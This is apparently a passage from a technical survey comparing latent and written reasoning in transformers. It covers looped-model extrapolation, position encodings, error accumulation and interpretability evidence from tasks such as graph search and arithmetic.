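The input is a matrix P in which each node's row gives some weight to the node itself and some to its neighbours. The power P^m spreads this weight to nodes up to m hops away, and as m grows, the node's weight spreads evenly over every node it can reach. The other matrix, E, has 1/N in every entry, so it contains no information about the graph.

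After t loops, the hidden state is

H(t) = E + w(t) × (P^(3^t) − E)

where w(t) is the weight on graph information. Attention in this model multiplies three copies of the hidden state together. That cubes the graph part, so each loop triples the distance that information has travelled. It also cubes the weight, and the learned parameters multiply the result by a constant, γ:

w(t+1) = γ × w(t)³, starting from w(0) = 1

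The weights are therefore γ, γ⁴, γ¹³, γ⁴⁰ and so on, or in general

w(t) = γ^((3^t − 1)/2)

If γ were exactly 1, extra loops would never do harm. But training usually settles on a slightly smaller value. After K training loops, the weight in P^(3^K) hasn't spread quite evenly, and δ measures the remaining error. Reducing w(K) reduces that error but blurs the boundaries between separate parts of the graph. The cost of blurring depends on κ, the average number of separate parts beyond the first. Training minimises

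w²δ + (1 − w)²κ

and the minimum is at w(K) = 1/(1 + δ/κ).

Suppose a model trains with K = 2 loops and δ/κ is 0.1. Then w(2) is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Since w(2) = γ⁴, γ is about 0.976, which looks harmless. Its effect grows quickly:

| Loops | Greatest distance covered | Weight on graph information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hops | 0.98 |
| 2 | 9 hops | 0.91 |
| 3 | 27 hops | 0.73 |
| 4 | 81 hops | 0.39 |
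| 5 | 243 hops | 0.06 |

The model classifies two nodes as connected if their entry in H(t) is large enough relative to the nodes' own entries, and the experiments set this threshold at half. In a test graph made of two separate 16-node chains (N = 32), the entry for two nodes on different chains is (1 − w)/32. Once the weight has spread evenly along each chain, a node's own entry is (1 − w)/32 + w/16. When w is below 1/3, the entry for nodes on different chains is more than half of a node's own entry, so the model predicts connections that don't exist.

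In the example, this happens at the fifth loop. At the fourth loop, the model still misses the connection between the two ends of each chain because very little weight has reached the far end. No number of loops works for this graph.

Training with more loops can create a range of test-time loop counts that work on longer chains. Yang and colleagues trained a model with three loops on chains of four nodes, and with six loops at test time it got every connection right on the two 16-node chains. It failed with too few or too many loops. For those training graphs, their formulas give a δ/κ of about 0.07 with two training loops and 0.0002 with three. The 16-node chains need about six loops, but a model trained with two would start failing after four, while one trained with three would start failing after ten.

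However, models with more training loops are harder to train. When γ started at about 0.96, models with six or eight loops stayed near their initial loss. Ten times as much computation was enough for the six-loop model to learn, but not the eight-loop one. Starting γ closer to 1 solved the problem, though such a model can already do part of the task before any training.

The model leaves out much of a real transformer, including the softmax that normally turns attention scores into proportions, the feed-forward layers, and the residual connections that add a layer's output to its input. The theory also assumes unlimited training graphs and a symmetrical starting point. In experiments on random graphs, the actual windows were wider than the theory guarantees. The margins in Kohli and colleagues' work rise and fall in a similar way, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

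### Different runs, different limits

Even with the same architecture, data and number of loops, some training runs extrapolate and others don't. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained 32 looped models for each of several ways of choosing the number of loops. The models were trained to add binary numbers with fewer than 20 digits and tested on 20 to 60 digits. Runs had similar accuracy on familiar lengths, but some stayed accurate far beyond the training range and others collapsed just outside it. Ordinary transformers all failed to extrapolate, so their results varied much less between runs.

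The researchers scored each model in two ways. The first score uses the best loop count for each problem, which requires knowing the right answer, and shows whether the model ever reaches that answer. The second uses the loop count at which the model's stopping rule would end the run. The table gives average accuracy on the longer problems, in percent, for addition and for copying a sequence. The spread is the standard deviation of the first score across runs, in percentage points.

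| Task | Loops in training | Best loop count | Chosen loop count | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Always 20 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 7.4 |
| | One per digit | 22.1 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| | One per digit, plus or minus up to 5 | 30.9 | 29.6 | 5.9 |
| | Learned | 45.0 | 39.2 | 2.7 |
| Copying | Always 20 | 62.3 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| | One per symbol | 68.7 | 43.8 | 13.2 |
| | One per symbol, plus or minus up to 5 | 55.9 | 54.4 | 8.5 |
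| | Learned | 43.2 | 41.3 | 2.7 |

A model trained with a fixed 20 loops loses about half its accuracy on addition when it gets no help choosing the loop count at test time. It reaches the right answer at some point but changes it as it keeps looping. Randomly varying the loop count during training nearly eliminates this loss, probably because the model then has to give the same answer at several neighbouring loop counts.

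In the learned version, a small added part of the network assigns a probability to each loop count. Training samples a count from these probabilities, scores the answer after that many loops, and raises the probability of counts that gave low loss. This gave the highest accuracy and the smallest spread across runs on addition, but on copying it had the lowest accuracy at the best loop count, again with the smallest spread. The copying runs varied little because they all learned a method that doesn't extrapolate well.

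A learned stopping rule can also make accuracy drop sharply on longer problems. Chen trained a model that decides for each node when to stop and is penalized for every extra loop. Nodes stopped after about three loops in one-hop problems and about 4.5 in problems of 8 to 12 hops. The model solved six-hop problems but was at chance from eight hops on. The stopping times are only a rough guide to how far information travelled, because nodes that are still running can keep relaying it after others have stopped. But the stopping times hardly increased as problems got longer, so the model probably stopped before finishing its search. Kuo and colleagues' rule has no penalty for extra loops.

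The starting weights can matter as much as the stopping rule. In Kohli and colleagues' main experiments, the starting weights made each block leave its input unchanged. When five runs of a five-loop model used ordinary random starting weights instead, extra loops made no difference to accuracy in one run. Another run improved and stayed accurate, and the other three improved to varying degrees and then got worse.

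### Keeping small errors from building up

If a model goes through the same block hundreds of times, even tiny errors in its hidden state matter. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) studied this in *LSTM-UT* using Rule 30, a simple rule for updating a row of on-or-off cells. Each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The rule is chaotic, so a single wrong cell soon makes much of the row wrong.

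The models started with a row of 64 cells and ran one loop per update. In training, they made 1 to 12 updates and were scored only on the final row. The input length is the same regardless of the number of updates, so unfamiliar positions can't explain a failure.

In the plain looped model, the block computes a change Δ(x) and adds it to the hidden state x. Kavuncu and Hafez's simplest alternative shrinks the old state slightly before adding the change:

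new x = 0.9x + Δ(x)

The two models have exactly the same number of parameters. The table compares them with some variants, over five runs each.

| Model | Entire row correct after 60 updates | Updates with at least 95% of rows correct | Loops needed to halve a small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 0% | 18–31 | 39 |
| Plain loop, input added again at every loop | 0% | 19–25 | 32 |
| Keeps 90% of the old state | 99.6% | At least 60 | 6 |
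| Keeps 50% of the old state | 99.98% | At least 60 | 1 |
| Separate memory that fades at a learned rate | 99.7% | At least 60 | 4 |

In the plain loop, an error stays at full strength unless the block corrects it. Multiplying the state by 0.9 at each loop would, on its own, halve an error in between six and seven loops, close to the measured six. Nearly all of the correction therefore comes from this multiplication rather than from anything the block learned.

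Six designs with a fading state reached 60 updates in all 30 runs. In 29 of those runs, more than half the rows were entirely correct after 1,000 updates, although no model had trained on more than twelve. But fading doesn't guarantee that a model will reach 60 updates, since a design that combined the factor of 0.9 with a learned gate on each change did so in only two of five runs.

Letting a model attend to its states from all previous loops didn't help, as it never stayed accurate for more than three updates beyond its training range. Fading doesn't improve memory either. In a separate test, models had to recall an earlier row after up to 20 updates. The plain loop recalled 53.8 percent of rows, the version that keeps 90 percent of its state recalled 53.7 percent, and the version that keeps half recalled 44.7 percent.

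Many other methods for stabilising a loop push the hidden state to settle, meaning that it stops changing. Settling is useful on a puzzle with one fixed answer but wrong on Rule 30, where the row has to keep changing. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) found that extra iterations raised a settling model's accuracy on Sudoku from 0.19 to 0.34 and left its accuracy on graph reachability at 0.92. Models whose states kept drifting gained nothing or got worse. Adding or removing one training loss term that rewards a settled final state switched a model between the two behaviours.

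A looped model can settle and still give a wrong answer. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) cites earlier evidence that stable looped models can fail on problems unlike those in training. Other work tries to make much longer runs useful. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) starts from a small recursive model whose accuracy peaks and then falls with more loops. The paper changes the model so that each loop receives a running average of earlier states, weighted toward recent ones.

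### What it means when the cliff moves

If extra loops let the model solve harder problems before its accuracy collapses, the original limit came at least partly from the loop budget. This is the cleanest of the tests because the weights stay the same. The size of the improvement is also evidence about the model's procedure. Kohli and colleagues' eight-loop model learned 16-hop chains, so it must cover at least two hops per loop on average, unless it has found another shortcut. If accuracy first rises with extra loops and then falls, the model's procedure reaches the answer but doesn't preserve it in later loops.

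If a wider model can solve harder problems before its accuracy drops sharply, this suggests that the narrow model lacked the capacity or precision to carry its procedure further. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from changing the number of loops, because a wider model has to be trained from scratch and may learn a different procedure. That is less of a concern in Chen's graph task, where the attention rule forces information to cross the graph one edge at a time, whatever the width.

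When the point where accuracy drops sharply varies with the random seed, it is a property of the individual training run. A claim that "looped models extrapolate to 30 digits" then needs a distribution of results across runs, and a comparison between latent and written reasoning needs many runs of both. One successful run shows that the architecture can extrapolate, but not that training will usually find the right procedure.

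A sharp drop in accuracy that stays in the same place despite all of these changes is the best sign that the model learned something too narrow. For example, Chen's graph models that were scored at every loop during training performed at chance on ten hops at every width, in every run and with any number of loops. The training caused this failure, not latent reasoning itself, since the same architecture solved ten hops when training scored only the final answer. An unfamiliar input format could produce an equally persistent drop, because running more loops doesn't make a position familiar if it never occurred in training.

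## How much of the difference comes from position encoding and problem format?

When a problem needs more steps, a model that writes out its reasoning has to keep writing past the point where its training examples stopped. A model limited to six latent thoughts always produces six, so harder problems don't push it past that point. Some of the gap between the two models on larger problems may therefore come from how they encode positions rather than how they reason.

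Position encoding could explain much of why written reasoning did so badly on deep graph searches. It can't explain why the latent models beat those that answered directly or used pause tokens, because none of these had to produce a longer output. Nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect, which would require training both written and latent reasoning models with several positional encodings.

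### Positions that never occurred in training

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, studied position encoding on a task that needs no reasoning. They trained a one-layer model to copy the second-to-last symbol in random strings of 8 to 16 symbols, then tested it on strings of up to 48. With rotary encoding, accuracy was still 83 percent at length 48, but with absolute encoding it fell to about 7 percent, close to the 5 percent expected from guessing, as soon as the strings were longer than any in training.

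In the absolute version, each position has its own learned vector. Position 30 never occurs in training, so its vector is never adjusted and contains no information about the task. The trained model keeps attending to a position within the range used in training, regardless of where the right symbol is. Singh and colleagues tried stretching the table of trained vectors, reusing the last vector, and rescaling the position numbers at test time, but accuracy stayed at chance.

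Rotary encoding rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on their positions. When attention compares a query q at position n with a key k at position t, the two rotations combine into one:

score = qᵀ R(t − n) k

R(t − n) depends only on the distance between the two positions. Looking back one place works the same way from position 48 as from position 16, so a rule such as "copy the previous symbol" applies at any length.

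The rule carries over only if the distance is familiar. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that rotary encoding has trouble at distances that never occurred in training. A written proof can easily reach such distances. Suppose a graph question has 38 premises of four tokens each. The first premise is about 172 tokens back at the start of the sixth step and about 196 at the start of the twelfth.

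Another relative scheme, ALiBi, penalises attention in proportion to distance. Its accuracy on the copying task was 97 percent when the target was one place back but 11 to 13 percent when the target was two places back, because the penalty always favours the nearest symbol. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* describes this penalty as harmful in arithmetic because a carry can start many digits away.

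A model can also do without positional encoding. It can still infer some order because each position attends only to earlier ones, and it has no untrained position vectors to cause errors. This works well when the model can find what it needs by content. Huang and colleagues, whose one-layer model looks up operations by the variables they mention, suggest that positional encodings may be a cause of failures on longer written reasoning. But without an encoding, a model has more trouble identifying adjacent tokens and often performs worse.

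Researchers sometimes choose the position encoding that extrapolates best before the main experiment. Kohli and colleagues used absolute position encoding for two-hop questions but none for longer chains, because omitting it had worked better in pilot studies. Their looped models' success on 24-hop chains therefore depends partly on that choice. Comparing that success with the failure of a model that writes out its reasoning and uses a different encoding would mix the effect of the encoding with the effect of writing out the reasoning.

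### Attention spreads thinner over longer inputs

Even when a model looks in the right place, it may not look hard enough. Attention weights have to add up to one, so every extra token takes a little away from the token that matters. If r is the average strength of the other tokens relative to the right one, the right one's share in an input of L tokens is

a(L) = 1 / (1 + (L − 1) × r)

For the copying task, Singh and colleagues fitted a slightly more flexible version, 1 / (0.82 + 0.022 × (L − 1)). This gives the right symbol about 87 percent of the attention at length 16 and 54 percent at length 48. The rotary model's attention always peaked in the right place, but its accuracy declined because the peak got lower.

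Removing the requirement that weights add up to one doesn't help. When Singh and colleagues removed it, the model still scored 96 percent at trained lengths but only 7 percent at length 48. The training strings no longer determined how the model treated distances longer than the strings themselves.

Longer inputs can also harm the performance of models with no positional encoding. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small looped transformers on chains of relations much like those of Kohli and colleagues. Each prompt gives a starting entity and then one relation per hop, so longer chains require longer prompts. The longest training prompts had 12 tokens, or 11 hops.

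One of Liang and colleagues' models keeps the current entity at the last position and updates it at each loop. On a 30-token prompt, it got only 5.5 percent of hops 12 to 19 right. They then ran the model on just the first 20 tokens and copied the hidden state at the last position into the 30-token run after the same number of loops. Accuracy on the next hop rose to 83.6 percent.

Both runs use the same hops and the same number of loops. The relations the model needs also have the same hidden states, because they can't attend to the ten extra relations that come after them. The extra relations affect only the last position. So most of the failure at those hops came from prompt length, even though all eight were deeper than any in training. This may be because attention is spread more thinly over a longer prompt, but the experiment doesn't test that.

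### Why written reasoning is affected more

A proof step such as "A is B." takes four tokens, so a six-step proof takes 24 tokens and a twelve-step proof takes 48. If the training proofs had at most six steps, the second half of a twelve-step proof falls at positions beyond any the model wrote in during training. The table compares this with the other regimes, assuming the question stays the same length.

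| Regime | Positions used before the answer, 6 steps | 12 steps | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six pause tokens | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Written steps | 24 | 48 | 24 |
| Six continuous thoughts | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| One continuous thought per step | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| One loop per step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fixed latent budget keeps a model from using positions it didn't see in training, but it also limits how much the model can compute. Giving the model one latent thought per step removes that limit but makes it use new positions, though only a quarter as many as a model that writes out its reasoning. A looped model uses no new positions, but it has to run for more loops than it did in training.

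A longer question affects every regime, but not equally. In Deng and colleagues' multiplication data, for example, the written working grows much faster than the question.

The proofs in Cheng and Zhang's experiment follow the pattern in the table. The larger graphs have about as many edges as the average training graph, so the prompts should be of familiar length, but the proofs are not. All five models use the GPTNeoX design, which normally has rotary encoding. The paper reports no runs with another encoding or with shifted positions. The written model may have failed because of the length of the proofs, the distance back to the premises, or the way it searches.

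Zeng and Zhang fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Qwen models on ProsQA, and accuracy with written reasoning also collapsed on deeper problems. Unfamiliar positions are a less likely explanation here, because these models had processed far longer texts in pretraining. They may instead have learned during fine-tuning how long a proof should be.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives an example of such a habit. A model learned to transform four-letter strings by applying one operation twice and writing out both steps. When asked to apply the operation only once, which should have been easier, it still wrote enough text for two steps and got the answer wrong. The model had seen all the positions in training, so the error came from the format it had learned.

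### Position coupling

Some tasks have a natural way of labelling positions that stays the same as problems grow. In addition, digits with the same place value belong together. Position coupling gives them the same label, wherever they stand in the text. Suppose a model has to write the answer to 57 + 48 with the units first, as 5, 0, 1:

| | Units (7, 8 and 5) | Tens (5, 4 and 0) | Hundreds (1) |
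|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 2, 5, 7 | 1, 4, 8 | 9 |
| Coupled labels | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3 |
| Coupled labels, random start | 17, 17, 17 | 18, 18, 18 | 19 |

With ordinary positions, the distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers. With coupled labels, matching digits share a label, so the model can find them by that label at any distance. During training, the labels start at a random number, so even short sums train the high labels that longer sums will need. The experimenter has to choose the highest label in advance, which limits the length of the problems the model can handle.

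Cho and colleagues used this for sums of many numbers. The model writes a running total after each number, and a second set of labels matches each total with the number to add next. They trained on sums of 2 to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, then tested on up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. A model with two layers and two attention heads per layer had a median accuracy of at least 90 percent at every combination of count and length. Their standard six-layer model never fell below 67.8 percent.

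For 30 numbers of 30 digits, the model has to write 1,023 tokens without a mistake. If errors were independent, solving 90 percent of these problems would mean about one error in 10,000 tokens. A transformer can therefore write out a procedure far beyond its training range when it can locate the tokens it needs, so text length alone doesn't make written reasoning fail.

Neither the labels nor the running totals were enough on their own. When models had to give the sum directly, they scored close to zero outside the training range, whether they used coupling, no position encoding, or FIRE, a learned relative encoding. Models that wrote out the running totals but used no encoding or FIRE failed completely at 13 numbers of 13 digits.

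Multiplication needs three sets of labels. In 37 × 925, the partial products are 185, 74 and 333. The first set matches the digits of each product with the digits of 37. The second matches each product with the digit of 925 that it came from, so 74 goes with the 2. The third gives the place values after the products are shifted left, so 74 counts as 740. The models in the multiplication results described earlier used these labels, and they extrapolated from training on up to 10 digits to 20 digits by 15.

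These labels mark which digits belong together, so the model doesn't have to learn that part of the task. Success with them shows that the model can repeat the remaining steps, but not that it learned how to line up the digits.

### Learned positions

*Position as Probability* (Lee, 2025) argues that hand-made labels stop working when the pattern they encode changes. Lee's method, PRISM, lets the model learn its own positions. For each token, the model keeps a probability for every possible position. It learns whether to move the position forward by one, move it back, leave it unchanged or reset it to zero with each new token. It then averages the vectors for all the positions, weighted by their probabilities.

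In Lee's format for written addition, each step takes five tokens but uses only one new pair of digits, so the pointer into the original numbers should move once every five tokens. An ordinary count of tokens can't represent this. PRISM models trained on written addition and multiplication with 10-digit numbers extrapolated to more than 30 digits.

The method also includes a small recurrent network that controls the moves, so a PRISM model differs from an ordinary transformer in more than its position encoding. It has a latent memory that most written-reasoning models lack.

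### The same positions with different written formats

Written reasoning can still fail on longer problems after the model has trained on all the positions it needs. Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with absolute position encoding on problems up to length 30 and tested them up to length 60. They started each training example at a random position, so the models also trained on the later positions. On parity, the models still failed beyond length 30 with an ordinary written format, but did well up to length 60 with another format.

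In the better format, the model alternates between writing "even" and "odd" until it has written one more word than the input has ones. For 1101, which has three ones, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. The model only has to compare two counts, without ever finding a particular bit.

On a task that tracks the order of five objects, adding labels for individual places in the text let models extrapolate to about 1.7 times the trained length. Results improved further when the text also recorded each change of value. The architecture and training setup were the same for every format, so written reasoning can extrapolate very differently depending on its format. A comparison that uses only one written format may therefore reflect that format more than the difference between explicit and latent reasoning.

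Format also matters when researchers only prompt a model. Kraus and colleagues gave three pretrained models worked examples, with or without numbers marking each place. The numbers generally helped, especially on longer problems. Without them, some scores were worse than guessing because the models failed to follow the instructions.

### Multiplication on a grid

Wei attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the layout of the text. In long multiplication on paper, each operation involves only neighbouring digits.

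Wei arranges two binary numbers on a grid where each cell contains the product of one bit from each number. At every step, the values move diagonally towards the first column, where each cell collects the values with the same place value. When a cell in that column contains 2 or more, it keeps the remainder after division by 2 and carries the rest to the next cell.

For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, all four products are 1. One goes in the ones place, two go in the twos place and one goes in the fours place. The two 1s in the twos place carry a 1 to the fours place, which then has two 1s and carries a 1 to the eights place. The result is 1001, which is 9.

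A cellular automaton updates every cell by applying the same rule to the cell and its neighbours. Wei trained a small neural network to learn one such rule from single steps, using numbers of 2 to 6 bits. The network has 321 parameters and rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, which removes small errors. Repeating the rule until nothing changed gave the right answer on every test, including 50 pairs of 4,096-bit numbers that took about 4,100 steps. All ten training runs with different seeds succeeded.

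Transformers failed on the same grid. Wei tested them with no positional encoding, with sinusoidal encoding (a fixed form of absolute encoding), and with rotary encoding. He also tested Mamba, which scans its input in sequence. All of these models learned to predict single steps perfectly in training, and their outputs were rounded in the same way. But their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat the steps on larger numbers.

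Neither a grid format nor accuracy on single steps is enough for a model to generalize to larger grids. The automaton's rule uses the same small neighbourhood however large the grid is, while a transformer's attention has to spread over more cells as the grid grows. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to this and argues that positional encodings add further patterns tied to grid size.

If that is right, the transformers should also make mistakes on a single step when the grid is larger than in training. The perfect single-step scores were measured on training-sized grids, so they don't show whether the errors come from larger grids or from repeated steps. Testing a single step on a larger grid would distinguish the two causes.

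The study provides little evidence about written and latent reasoning. The grid contains all the digit products before the network starts, arranged so that matching place values come together. Computing and arranging these products is much of what Bai and colleagues' internalised model had to do itself. The network only has to add and carry, and it is trained on the correct result of every step. It repeats one block like a looped transformer, but it learns from visible intermediate results like a model that writes out its steps.

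### Controls that separate length from depth

The simplest control is to increase the number of hops while keeping the input the same length. In the chain experiment by Yang and colleagues, the training and test graphs both had 32 nodes, so a larger input couldn't have caused the looped model to fail. For written reasoning, this control fixes only the length of the question, because the proof still gets longer.

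The opposite control keeps the hops the same and makes the input longer, as in the versions of the example graph with reworded premises or an unrelated chain. Liang and colleagues similarly compare the same hops in a short prompt and a long one.

Researchers can also train the vectors for later positions by padding the training examples or starting them at random positions, but neither method teaches the model to write longer proofs. Random starts also don't prepare it to attend to more tokens at once, although padding can if the model is able to attend to the padding tokens.

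The regimes should use the same positions to isolate the effect of feeding hidden states back in. Aswal and colleagues do this in their comparison with learned blanks, and Cheng and Zhang do it in theirs with pause tokens.

| Study | Regimes | Control for position or length | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Zhang | Direct, written, pause tokens, continuous thought | Same number of premises at every depth | Written proofs get longer; one encoding |
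| Aswal and colleagues | Continuous thought, learned blanks | Same positions with and without feedback | Performance on deeper problems |
| Cho and colleagues | Direct, written | Several encodings for each regime; random starting labels | Latent reasoning |
| Kraus and colleagues | Written, in several formats | Random starting positions | Other encodings and regimes |
| Liang and colleagues | Looped | Same hops in shorter and longer prompts | Written reasoning |
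| Yang and colleagues | Looped | Same number of nodes in training and testing | Written reasoning |

Only Cho and colleagues tested combinations of reasoning regime and position encoding. With FIRE or no position encoding, writing out the running totals seems to help only slightly on longer sums, but with coupled labels it helps a great deal. An experiment with a single encoding would have given a misleading estimate of how much written reasoning can help.

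For graph searches, a simpler test would give the model that writes out its steps the first eleven steps of a correct twelve-step proof and ask for the last one. This rules out failures caused by its own earlier mistakes or by stopping too soon. A second version could move the later of those eleven steps to familiar positions. If the model succeeds only when the steps are moved, the position was the problem. If it succeeds in both versions, it can still carry out a single step that late in a proof, so its failures on whole proofs must begin earlier or come from stopping too soon.

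## What further evidence shows that two regimes use different algorithms?

An accuracy curve doesn't show how a model found its answers, even when researchers control for position and format. The most convincing experiments change a hidden state partway through the computation and check whether the answer changes as it would under the proposed algorithm.

Few studies have done this to two regimes on the same problems. The clearest case comes from Cheng and Zhang, whose bottleneck model seems to search step by step while their pause-token model doesn't. Claims that latent models explore several paths at once have weaker support, and they look wrong for fine-tuned models on ProsQA.

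### When accuracy curves mislead

In the example graph, a model could search forward from A or backward from both candidates:

| Steps taken | Forward from A | Backward from D | Backward from I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | D | I |
| 1 | B, E | C | H |
| 2 | C, F | B | G |
| 3 | D | A | None |

Both searches find the answer, D, after three steps. Both need one step per hop, so if they are equally reliable, their accuracy is the same at every path length. If each has only six steps, both fail at seven hops.

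We can tell a forward search from a backward search by changing the last edge of each chain so that C leads to I and H leads to D, which makes I the right answer. A forward search has the same states as before until its third step, while a backward search differs from its first step, because D now leads back to H. If we copy the state after one step on the changed graph into a run on the original graph, a forward search still answers D, but a backward search answers I.

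One algorithm can also produce different curves, as in the earlier example of two models with 95 and 99 percent accuracy per step. Even a single set of weights can produce two curves, as Chen's looped model did with six loops and with eight.

### Which internal evidence counts for most

The table ranks the main kinds of internal evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What researchers do | How it can mislead |
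|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Recover an intermediate value from a hidden state | The model may never use the value |
| Matching | Compare a series of hidden states with an algorithm's states | Training can produce the same series in a model that works differently |
| Removal | Delete or scramble a hidden state | Another route may take over, or the damage may be too broad |
| Predicted change | Swap in a state from another problem and predict the new answer | Another algorithm may predict the same change |

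Researchers often decode hidden states with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier state to see which tokens score highest. Aswal and colleagues used it on models trained on school maths problems. They decoded intermediate results more often from the learned blanks of a model with no feedback than from CODI's latent thoughts, although CODI was far more accurate.

Allowing for numbers taken from the question, Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered correct working from the models' thoughts in 71 to 93 percent of the maths problems the models got right, but only 24 to 36 percent of those they got wrong. This link between decoding and success is more informative than decoding alone, but it doesn't show that the models used the decoded values.

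A series of states is less likely than a single value to match by accident, but the match may come from the training schedule. Aswal and colleagues first found Coconut's frontier-like pattern in a model without feedback. When they then kept the feedback but mixed examples from other training stages into each stage, the pattern reversed, and the probability on frontier nodes fell with depth instead of rising. On these problems, the pattern depends more on the training schedule than on the feedback.

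Removing the thoughts had very different effects on the two tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent for versions of GPT-2.

| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts | Without | School maths, with thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned blanks | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

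The mixed-stage model did better at maths when its thoughts were removed. Its training still included writing out its steps, so it probably went back to writing them out. Removing thoughts can therefore switch a model to another regime instead of disabling part of its algorithm.

Scrambling a state can do too much damage to show how much a model relies on it. Cui and colleagues added strong noise to the last thought of a Llama model trained with Coconut, and its ProsQA accuracy stayed at 99.4 percent. When they did the same to the last reasoning token of a model that writes out its steps, accuracy fell from 90.6 to 0.4 percent. Guessing between the candidates would score about 50 percent, so the noise must have stopped the model from giving a valid answer, and the fall doesn't measure how much the model relied on its reasoning.

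Swapping in a state from another problem is a harder test to pass, because the researcher has to predict the new answer. It isn't conclusive either, since Aswal and colleagues point out that interventions can put a model into states it never normally reaches and that the results can fit several mechanisms.

### CODI on longer and longer chains

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used all of these methods except matching on small models trained with CODI. Each problem is a list of numbers. The model starts with the first number, then repeatedly multiplies by the next one and adds 1, modulo 50:

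s(1) = x(1)

s(t) = s(t−1) × x(t) + 1 (mod 50)

In a two-hop problem with inputs 3, 7 and 4, the values are 3, 22 and 39, and 22 is the intermediate value the model needs. The standard model has three layers and six thoughts. Liang and Pan trained a separate model for each chain length, using chains up to that length, so they studied longer problems but not extrapolation.

On two-hop problems, the intermediate value is readable in all six thoughts. The logit lens gives it an average probability of 36 to 71 percent, and a linear probe finds it almost every time.

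To see where the model uses this value, Liang and Pan paired problems with the same last input but different intermediate values, and copied one hidden state from one run to the other. In a separate test, they blocked the answer stage's attention to all but one of the thoughts and the markers around them. The table shows some of the results.

| Position | Copying its state gives the other problem's answer | Accuracy when only this position is left open |
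|---|---|---|
| Marker before the thoughts | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |

The first row suggests that the model computes 22 before any feedback. The answer stage can't get the value directly from that marker, so the early thoughts have to carry it forward. In these problems, the feedback therefore mostly delivers a result that the model has already worked out. The last row shows that decoding isn't enough, because the sixth thought contains a readable 22, but replacing it never switches the answer to the other problem's.

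The last input reaches the answer without passing through the thoughts. Liang and Pan changed this input, which made the model fail, and then restored hidden states from the correct run. Restoring a thought recovered none of the lost accuracy, while restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of it. So just before it answers, the model combines the 22 from its thoughts with the 4 from the question.

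Three-hop problems have two intermediate values. In most runs, the earlier value was readable in the first thoughts and the later one at the marker after the last thought. Restoring hidden states had its main effects in the same order, which supports a step-by-step computation. But in some runs, only the later value was readable.

On chains of four or more hops, usually only the last intermediate value before the answer was still readable, and sometimes the last two. On a seven-hop chain, for example, the value after five steps appeared in the early thoughts and the value after six steps in the later ones. Liang and Pan call this a late bottleneck. They found it even on 31-hop chains, and varying the number of thoughts from one to 20 didn't reliably produce a longer sequence of readable values.

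Their explanation is that many steps erase information. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, and multiplying by 25 preserves only whether a number was odd or even. About 59 percent of the multipliers from 1 to 49 erase something. With a prime modulus such as 41, no nonzero multiplier does. Accuracy dropped sharply in that case, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. Liang and Pan found the same contrast when they replaced the arithmetic with lookup tables, some of which erased information.

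This explains why a model can ignore the start of a long chain, but it doesn't reduce the chain to two steps. An early value has no effect on the answer only when the product of the later multipliers is divisible by 50, which takes about ten steps on average. Restoring states after a change to an earlier input also recovered some accuracy, so those inputs still affect the answer. Like the models that tracked rearrangements, the model may combine several steps at once without forming each intermediate value, so the absence of those values doesn't show that it skipped the steps.

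### How superposition could arise in training

In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, one thought represents every node the search has reached, which they call superposition. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) distinguishes this from an older use of the word in interpretability research, where it describes how networks represent features.

It isn't obvious why training would produce this, since each training example shows only one path. *Emergence of Superposition* gives an explanation based on how strongly a thought attends to edges that start at nodes it already contains. If this strength, μ, is zero, the model treats all edges alike and can't search. If it is very large, the nodes with the most incoming edges crowd out the rest. During training, μ changes in proportion to

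d − F(μ)

where d is the number of edges from explored nodes into the correct next node, and F(μ) is the average of that number over the nodes the model currently predicts.

Suppose two explored nodes lead to X and one leads to Y, and Y is correct, so d is 1. Raising μ moves the prediction towards X and F(μ) towards 2. Training stops raising μ when F(μ) reaches 1, while both X and Y still have some weight. If X were correct, μ would keep growing. It would also keep growing if training rewarded the model for predicting any reachable node, so showing the model a single path can preserve alternatives better than rewarding all of them.

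In an experiment with a two-layer model trained from scratch, a measure of μ levelled off after about 125 passes through the data, but it kept rising when training rewarded every reachable node. After training with at most two thoughts, the model already attended to the right edges in its third and fourth thoughts, which suggests it had learned a reusable step. But the theory simplifies the model considerably. It leaves out softmax and the second layer's feed-forward network, and assumes that the first layer has already learned to copy each edge's two nodes.

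### More varied answers from latent reasoning

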